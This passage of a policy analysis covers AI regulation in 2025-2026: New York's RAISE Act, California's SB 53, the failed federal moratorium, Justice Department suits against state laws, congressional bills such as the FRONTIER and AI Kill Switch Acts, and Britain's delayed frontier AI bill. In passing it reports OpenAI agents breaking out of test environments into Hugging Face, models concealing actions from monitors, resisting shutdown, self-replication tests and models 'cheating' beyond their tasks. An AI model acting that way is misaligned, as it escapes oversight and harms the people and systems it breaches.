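New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Newsom had used a veto to get a weaker law, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated, and would sign the bill only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with language close to SB 53. She signed it in December 2025, and the agreed amendments became law on 27 March 2026. They removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, though AlgeriaTech reports that the law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

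Illinois' SB 315 revives independent audits of frontier developers, an idea that California dropped. Audits required by law would be harder to abandon than those in the White House accord, but developers could still pick lenient auditors. Two California bills address that problem. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The defence gives companies a reason to accept outside checks, but certifiers who compete for customers may be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the crash of 2008. AB 1405 was designed to make AI auditors register with the state and meet standards of independence.

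SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Outsiders can't easily judge how well SB 53 is working, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state does not have to produce its first anonymised summary of them until 2027.

The most aggressive state action against a frontier developer relies on older laws. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the attorneys general of eight states, seven of them Republicans, sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 for unfair and deceptive trade practices. Most of their complaints concern harm to children and misleading claims about safety. Arizona also alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting break-ins from consumers. The states seek injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI has specific safeguards in place,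 whereas SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek only fines.

These lawsuits give some support to the view that existing law is enough, but they came only after the harm and depend heavily on what OpenAI had told the public.

### The moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate rules require provisions in such a bill to concern federal money, so Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on new broadband funding.

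Republicans then turned against the clause. Seventeen Republican governors didn't want to lose the power to protect their residents. Senator Marsha Blackburn was worried about children online and about musicians in her state of Tennessee, where a 2024 law protects their voices from AI imitation. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted she had voted for the House bill without knowing the clause was in it. Blackburn and Cruz briefly agreed on a five-year ban with exceptions for laws on subjects such as child safety, but she withdrew because she thought the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

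The size of the majority overstates opposition to the moratorium, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. The vote is also weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, since the Republicans who defeated the moratorium talked mostly about children, artists, states' rights and the power of technology companies. The moratorium was so broad that it threatened laws conservatives liked, and frontier safety bills benefited from the backlash. A narrower one aimed only at frontier safety laws might have met much less resistance.

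Supporters tried again that autumn to pass pre-emption through the defence bill, which can carry unpopular clauses because Congress passes it every year. Trump publicly demanded a single federal standard, but several Republican governors and members of Congress objected again, and the party's leaders left pre-emption out of the text they released in December.

### The December order and the lawsuits

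Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to put pressure on states over their AI laws, which a president can't repeal by order. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reports that he had the Justice Department create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge those laws. The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" laws for the task force by 11 March. States with such laws would lose access to a federal broadband programme's funds for purposes other than building networks. That condition looks legally weak, since Congress set the programme's terms and the Senate had just refused to add a similar condition.

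MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI* quoted Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, as saying that without Congress the president had "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws or punish states for passing them. The first such challenge was to Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring. The president's order had singled out the act. Musk's company xAI challenged it in court on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

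The Justice Department argued that Colorado's AI Act itself encouraged discrimination, because it exempted systems meant to increase diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the government's complaint did not mention effects on other states. The administration had justified its campaign against state AI laws by the cost of conflicting rules, but did not use that argument in its first big case. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled. The lawsuit probably helped bring about the change, though Polis had been doubtful about the law since signing it in 2024, and the state had already postponed it.

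Minnesota has kept its ban on AI tools that turn photographs of real people into nude images. xAI sued in July, claiming that the ban violated free speech, and the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. As AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains, the judge did not discuss whether the company was likely to win, and xAI has appealed.

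Neither case involved a frontier safety law. SB 53 has no equivalent of the diversity exemption that the department attacked in Colorado, but xAI's other claims in that case could threaten it more. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports that xAI also objected to the Colorado law's disclosure duties as compelled speech, and SB 53 consists largely of disclosure duties. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of content. A state has a better case for requiring safety reports on a product than for requiring opinions about speech, but no court has settled which of these a frontier framework more closely resembles.

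On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed another approach, a policy statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law. By late November, it was still unclear whether the commission's theory or the Justice Department's task force would produce a court ruling before Congress acted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

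In October Attorney General Todd Blanche merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which is concerned mainly with criminals and foreign states that misuse AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the new group took over the earlier one's staff and open cases, so it can still sue states. But one of the new group's leaders spoke of pressing companies to maintain safeguards over how their systems behave, which is close to what SB 53 requires.

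ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump had warned them not to.

### One national rule or none

People who take AI risk seriously can still want a single national rule. Developers sell much the same model in every state, so one large state's law may lead them to change their practices nationwide, and a decision made in California then affects people in Texas. If states make conflicting demands, companies also spend more on lawyers and less on their products, and start-ups have the least money to spare. Trump said that if companies needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states, you could forget it".

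In Colorado, xAI made a constitutional version of the argument, based on the limits courts place on state interference with interstate commerce. It said the law applied to any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was, and burdened companies too much. This argument will be hard to win because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pigs live in other states.

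Developers still face few differing state rules on frontier safety. At least 38 states had AI laws by January 2026, but CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that most state AI bills the year before dealt with matters such as deepfakes and telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. California and New York have similar frontier laws, so a developer can write one safety framework for both and report incidents by the earlier deadline. Neither state requires approval before release. California's SB 53 also lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state designates one. Compliance would cost more if more states added their own audits or tests.

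California accepts the case for uniform rules within its own borders. SB 53 overrides any rule on catastrophic AI risk that a city or county has adopted since the start of 2025, but it puts a state rule in place of the local ones. The ten-year moratorium would have overridden state laws without putting a federal rule in their place.

Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives two precedents in which Congress overrode the states. Under the Clean Air Act, states have little freedom to set emission limits for new cars, but federal limits apply instead. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it stopped states from regulating fares and routes and left them to the market. This is a precedent for overriding state rules without replacing them, but only for prices and services, because federal aircraft safety rules stayed in force. The moratorium would have been more like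 ending those safety rules too.

The moratorium could have removed Congress's reason to write a good law just as easily as it could have given Congress time to write one. Companies that face several state laws have a reason to support a single federal law, but they lose much of that reason if Congress suspends the state laws first. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules after California and New York had acted, although the summer's break-ins may have influenced the company more.

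The bills now before Congress differ on whether federal law should be a floor, which would guarantee a minimum everywhere and let states go further, or a ceiling, which would give companies a single rule. Under a floor, the strictest large state could still set the standard for the whole country, so a floor would not satisfy people whose main complaint is that California already sets it.

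## Congress, campaign money and the 2026 elections

Polls show that most Americans want more regulation of AI, and in November 2026 voters elected a Congress more likely to pass some. Most of the leading frontier safety bills have sponsors from both parties. But members disagree about what should happen to state laws, and President Trump, who has called the issue a "hoax", can veto anything they pass.

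### Support and salience

Support is the share of people who tell pollsters they favour a policy, while salience is how much the issue affects their votes. A policy can have a lot of support but little salience, and politicians can then safely ignore it.

Support for regulating AI is high even in polls by organisations that don't campaign for it. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university research centre, in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) agreed. The Quinnipiac poll mentioned earlier, in which 71% favoured stricter guardrails, was also run by a university.

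Advocates tend to cite larger majorities. The Future of Life Institute paid for the poll in which 87% of Republican voters wanted a power to block dangerous models. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He works for 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to take jobs that reduce AI risk, so he had a motive to pick striking figures. But the question he cites mentions a drawback of regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's did not. The difference between 53% and almost 80% of Republicans may also come from the wording, since someone can want to keep safety rules and still think there are enough of them.

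How much AI mattered to voters is harder to measure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% called them a "crucial or major factor", apparently from the same poll. The question combines two subjects, so a voter angry about electricity prices could have said yes without having any view on losing control of AI. Voters can also call several issues major without ranking them. Wiblin, who would have liked AI to matter more, puts it perhaps fourth or fifth among the reasons for the result.

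The local votes on data centres have the same problem. Crowell & Moring count over 40 successful ballot measures to restrict them. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, gives a lower count of about 33 restrictive measures passed, with roughly 45 measures on the ballot. Opponents of data centres did very well on either count, but Landes attributes the votes mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The results therefore don't show whether residents want safety tests for the models that would have run in those data centres.

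### Money in the campaign

The AI industry funded campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants a single, light national standard for AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

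This kind of spending can affect legislation even when it doesn't change who wins a seat. A legislator who sees a super PAC attack a colleague over a safety bill may decide to work on something else. Nobody can count the bills that legislators choose not to write for this reason.

Safety groups also pressured individual sponsors. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Representative Lori Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation", ArcaMax reported. In November Trahan announced that her bill would leave stronger state laws in place. The Democrats' victory that month had strengthened her position, so the advertisements may have had little effect on her decision.

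### What the election changed

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues think states may now move faster than Congress.

The victory was too broad for AI to be the main explanation. Democrats won Senate seats in Mississippi, South Carolina and Kansas, where few people can have based their vote on frontier models. Individual races are also hard to interpret. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat with a plan to ban superintelligence, but his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had also said that AI development needed to slow down. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, but a Democrat would almost certainly have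 won there anyway.

William Lawrence's election to a House seat in Michigan is the clearest case of local anger influencing safety politics. He built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. His voters may have cared only about the data centres, but their representative will also support a pause. The election probably did more for AI safety by changing who sits in Congress than through anything members learned from it about voters' views on catastrophic risk.

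### The main proposals

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below:

1. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model it deploys and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
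2. If it has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years and earned more than $50 million, it must publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. An independent auditor checks each year that it does.
3. If it has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion, it must also hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

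Unlike an auditor under the White House accord, the verifier would judge whether a company's controls are good enough. Developers would still choose their own verifiers, but a verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a permissive standard for "good enough" safeguards. They are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. For example, a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage has an expected loss of $1 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were worth more than that, even if the people who benefit are not the people at risk. A more useful model could pass with a much higher chance of disaster.

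The bill also lets officials raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Raising them could keep the law from covering harmless models. But training is also becoming more efficient, and if a dangerous model one day needs fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring it under the law.

The same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require large companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident such as a model concealing its actions from a monitoring system. Defying the order could cost a company $20 million a day.

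This bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out, it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others, whereas the break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible, so the drafters may not have considered such a case. The FRONTIER Act would fit the break-in better because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident.

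On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), quotes Jacobs as saying that companies "write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments". Maloy, a Utah Republican, wanted outsiders to check the companies' work.

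Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a duty of care, which would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the senators were still discussing how much power the government should have. They had not published a text by mid-September.

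Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go furthest. Their bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a federal agency exists to oversee it, and would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria for superintelligence include being able to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Some existing models already do the first two, so the scope of the ban depends heavily on whether a system must meet every criterion or only some.

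Anthropic has written a draft of its own, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises.

| Proposal | Threshold | Main duties | Power to stop a model | State laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | More than 10^26 operations; higher tiers by revenue and spending | Safety framework, incident reports, audits, licensed verifiers | Commerce Department, for 45 days and then 90 at a time | Ceiling on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
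| Trahan's revision | No change announced | Adds wider incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when AI helps build new models | No change announced | Floor |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million of computing; at least $500 million in yearly revenue from the system | Ability to shut down; incident reports within 15 days | Homeland Security, after an incident | No pre-emption clause |
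| SAFE AI Act (outline) | "Frontier" models, no figure announced | Safety framework, incident reports, outside checks | Emergency power for serious and immediate danger | Floor |
| Senate draft | Most advanced models | Duty of care against catastrophic risk | Government may block a release; company may go to court | Ceiling |
| Sanders-Casar | Pause above 10^25 operations | Review by a new federal agency; ban on superintelligence | Pause written into the law; up to 20 years in prison | No override reported |
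| Anthropic's draft | Very large models, plus $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research | Tests, safety plans, incident reports, outside evaluators | Commerce Department must ask a federal judge | Ceiling on some subjects |

Anthropic has since asked for more than it did in that draft. On 30 November Amodei proposed independent tests, a government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. He also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which partly answers critics who ask why worried companies don't slow themselves down. He still thought a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*. Casar replied that Congress had to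 ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

Other members want to change the industry's structure as well. Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, AI companies valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress to operate, and no company could own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't define "AI company". Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have a more modest proposal, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models for risks including loss of control.

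### Who should be able to shut down a model?

The Cato Institute objects that a government able to shut down dangerous models quickly could also shut down models whose content it dislikes. It cites the administration's treatment of Anthropic, which is a fair example because the Commerce Department cut off two models in June with a letter it never published. Cato accepts that a law might cover emergencies, but wants it to set a clear threshold, name one responsible agency, put the burden of proof on the government and require a judge's approval before any shutdown.

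The proposals differ most on when a judge gets involved. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and the developer could then ask for a quick hearing and go to court. The restriction on Anthropic in June lasted only 18 days, so a similar order could do all its damage within the provisional period if the hearing were slow. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies even less protection. A company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if the department didn't answer within five days. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

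Cato admits that judicial review takes time, which could matter a lot when an attack like the one on Hugging Face takes three days. But courts can issue temporary orders within hours, and a judge doesn't need to understand how a model works to ask what evidence officials have. One compromise would let officials stop a model for a few days, after which the order would lapse unless a judge confirmed it. This wouldn't satisfy Cato entirely, but it would leave much less room for abuse than 45 days.

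The clear threshold Cato wants would be harder to achieve. Cato approves of the definition in Anthropic's draft, which refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These numbers are precise, but officials have to issue an emergency order before the harm happens, so they and judges would be arguing about a forecast. Two competent experts could easily disagree about whether a model is likely to help someone kill 50 people.

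The danger of abuse would remain if Congress rejected these bills, because the administration already has the export-control powers it used in June. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. That is an improvement, though an official could avoid that procedure by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign adversary. Anthropic's draft would close more of this gap by barring every other federal agency from suspending a model.

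### The argument over state laws

The sponsors' original bargain was that companies would accept federal duties in return for a single set of rules. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

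The July bill narrowed the override to risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, and kept state laws on matters such as child protection. In those areas, it is stricter than California's SB 53. Both set penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the federal penalty could apply each day, so a company that went 30 days without publishing its framework could owe $30 million. States would therefore lose little protection at first, but they would lose the power to respond when Congress fails to keep up. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

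Industry groups still want a single national standard. One, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook as* (2026) notes that the figure relies on the association's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of the value of overriding a few rules for the largest developers.

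Trahan's revision could therefore gain Democratic support but lose Republican support. Obernolte had not agreed to it by the end of November. Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat from January, says he would reject a bill that makes federal standards a ceiling. The dispute doesn't follow party lines exactly, because Maloy wants to leave room for Utah's own laws. A floor would also create disputes for the courts to settle. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective", which will be hard to judge when a state has a shorter reporting deadline than the federal law but a narrower definition of an incident.

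### Sixty votes, the veto and the committees

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so a bill with every Democrat's support would still need four Republicans. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get them, and names Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republicans who have pushed for action. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House, who would be voting against a president of their own party on an issue he has taken up personally.

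Republican leaders have shown little interest in regulating AI. In September Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies "can self-regulate" and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), several senators told reporters that their party's policy lunch that week had not covered AI regulation in any depth, even though the heads of leading AI companies had just called for action. Thune and Cruz were at least negotiating, but from January they will no longer run the Senate and its Commerce Committee.

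Large majorities do support action on the concerns that voters expressed most directly. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. That is more than enough to override a veto, but the same senators might not vote for safety tests.

Even members who agree on the aim compete for control of AI policy. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), while the AI Kill Switch Act is before Homeland Security. The two bills give different departments the power to stop a model, so choosing between them would make one department and its committees more important. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against one to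 protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't given his view on the idea. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills, though a caucus can't send a bill to the floor.

To deal with the veto, supporters of regulation could start with measures that might attract very large majorities, such as better protection against the theft of model weights. They could also attach safety rules to a bill that Congress has to pass, as some members are now trying to do with chip export controls in the annual defence bill. Trump could veto that too, but Congress overrode his veto of a defence bill in January 2021, so a veto threat is weaker against a defence bill than against a separate AI bill.

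They could instead persuade Trump. Sanders told NPR that Trump "changes his mind every day" (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats in the*). Trump signed a voluntary AI order in June after refusing a similar one in May, but he has yet to support a binding safety duty. Cato expects the veto to stop everything except narrow legislation, which it welcomes.

Lieu hoped to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ended, but in late November it was still in committee. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

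## Britain's promised AI bill

British ministers face few of the obstacles that hold up AI bills in Washington. A government with a majority in the House of Commons controls most of the timetable, the House of Lords can delay a bill but seldom stops it, and there is no presidential veto. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in July 2024 after promising a law on frontier AI. By early December 2026, neither of the two Labour prime ministers since that election had introduced one, although Britain has a public testing body that other countries have copied.

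### How the bill slipped

In its 2024 manifesto Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes Peter Kyle, technology secretary until September 2025, as explaining that this meant putting the existing voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and making frontier companies release their safety data. Such a law would have covered a few large firms, so the usual worry about burdening start-ups hardly applied.

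The commitment soon became vaguer. In the King's Speech of July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans, ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but they did not name a bill. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reported that the government had pulled one from the speech at the last minute without explaining why. A draft was then supposed to be ready by the end of 2024, but Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* noted in March 2026 that none had appeared.

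By June 2025 the government had changed its plan. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian news report, describes the original bill as a narrow one that would have required companies to submit their models to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. The government had postponed it to align with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would also cover copyright, to be introduced in the next session of Parliament.

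Ministers were already in a bitter dispute over copyright. They had proposed letting developers train models on protected work unless the owner opted out, and Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush were among the artists who objected. The Lords voted to make AI companies disclose what protected material they used, but the government refused to give way. Including copyright in the frontier AI bill might have won artists' support for it, but it also meant that safety testing had to wait until the AI and creative industries reached a settlement on copyright.

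The next session brought no comprehensive bill either. Ministers had talked of a consultation in late autumn 2025, but it had not begun by March 2026. Computer Weekly pointed out that the government itself had indicated that frontier AI needed a new act of Parliament. But when ministers discussed regulation, they increasingly talked about things other than frontier AI. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the "vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", meaning by whichever regulator oversees the hospital, bank or employer using them. This was consistent with Labour's manifesto pledge, which was to regulate only the small minority of systems at the frontier.

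In July a minister was asked in the Lords about AI legislation and instead offered a "regulation for growth Bill". Its purpose was to make sure that regulation "drives the growth we need", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

LabourList blamed the delay on "competing priorities", which doesn't explain why the government put other bills first. Parliamentary time is limited, but the government decides which bills get it, and a narrow bill needs less time than the comprehensive one that replaced it.

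### Growth, Washington and inference

In January 2025, around the time the draft bill was due, the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan. The plan, written by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, made 50 recommendations on matters such as data centres, computing power and the use of AI in public services. Kyle introduced it to the Commons in *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan*, promising to "grow the economy, backing British business". A year later, the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* review listed an AI Growth Lab, where companies could try out products in real settings and deploy them faster.

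The plan did not rule out a law on frontier AI, and Clifford recommended that ministers keep supporting the testing institute. But the plan also made ministers responsible for attracting investment from some of the companies that such a law would bind. Britain's race argument therefore differs a little from America's. British ministers worry less about losing the lead in frontier AI to China than about losing data centres and laboratories to other countries.

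That September, Prime Minister Keir Starmer and President Trump signed a Tech Prosperity Deal, and US companies announced about £31 billion of spending in Britain. Hansen argues in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, an opinion piece in a left-wing magazine, that the deal sealed a light-touch policy shaped by large technology companies. But ministers had missed their first deadline nine months before the deal and had postponed the narrow bill by June, so the signing can't have caused those delays. The hope of a deal could have influenced ministers earlier, but Hansen cites no document or witness to show that a company or an American official asked for the delay.

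The evidence for growth as a motive is much better, because ministers often said publicly that they wanted AI investment. The claim that ministers wanted to stay in line with Trump comes from press reports, and Mediafax doesn't attribute it to a named minister. It is plausible, given that Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration that February. Lobbying may well have mattered too. In City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, said that AI companies were lobbying governments to stall regulation, but he was speaking generally and has a cause to promote.

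Public opposition was not the obstacle to the bill. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% of people in Britain said the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk.

### A testing institute that needs permission

Ministers could delay the bill partly because Britain already had the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Its staff test models, try to defeat the safeguards that companies put on them, and advise ministers. The American equivalent gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The British budget would then be about $80 million.

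Ministers use evidence from its tests. In May 2026 it reported that, from late 2024 onwards, the cyber tasks that the best models could be relied on to finish had been doubling in length about every five months, and that the newest models were well above that trend. Narayan told Reuters that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

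Kyle changed the institute's name in February 2025, three days after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris. He said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, and he gave it a new team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child abuse. He also said its work would not otherwise change, and its work on loss of control did continue. That April the institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission. In July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

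More recently, the institute's researchers have studied "cheating", in which a model goes beyond its task or breaks the rules it was given. They suggest that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Although its name now refers to security, the institute still works on safety in the full sense. Its American counterpart, which was similarly renamed, gave much less prominence to loss of control.

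The institute's weakness is that no law requires developers to give it access to their models. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give it early access under voluntary agreements, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. A company that disliked the institute's findings could give it less time with the next model, or none. The narrow bill that ministers postponed would have removed this choice.

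In autumn 2026 it became clear that the institute also needed Washington's consent. The Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from accessing frontier models. On 12 October Narayan announced that testing had resumed, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British statute would not have solved this, because an American company cannot hand over a model that its government forbids it to share. Parliament could forbid the company to release an untested model in Britain, but British users would then go without it because of a decision made in Washington.

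### Parliament's demands in 2026

In December 2025, more than 100 MPs and peers called for tighter AI rules in a campaign run by ControlAI. The technology department replied that AI was already regulated. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister the same month. He abolished the technology department but gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. In August, Narayan said ministers could legislate if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public.

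In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September about the summer's incidents. The AI Security Institute was itself among the organisations that had reported one. Narayan wrote that the ability to "understand, secure, and control these systems" had to advance with them, but did not announce a frontier bill.

A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, went much further. It asked for a comprehensive AI bill, much wider than the one in the manifesto, with a single regulator and duties that matched the risk of each system. In its reply of 20 November, the government stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. That is a reasonable answer on issues such as discrimination in hiring, but a poor one on frontier models, because an accident during a developer's internal testing may happen before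 any bank or hospital has used the model, and so before a sector regulator has anything to oversee.

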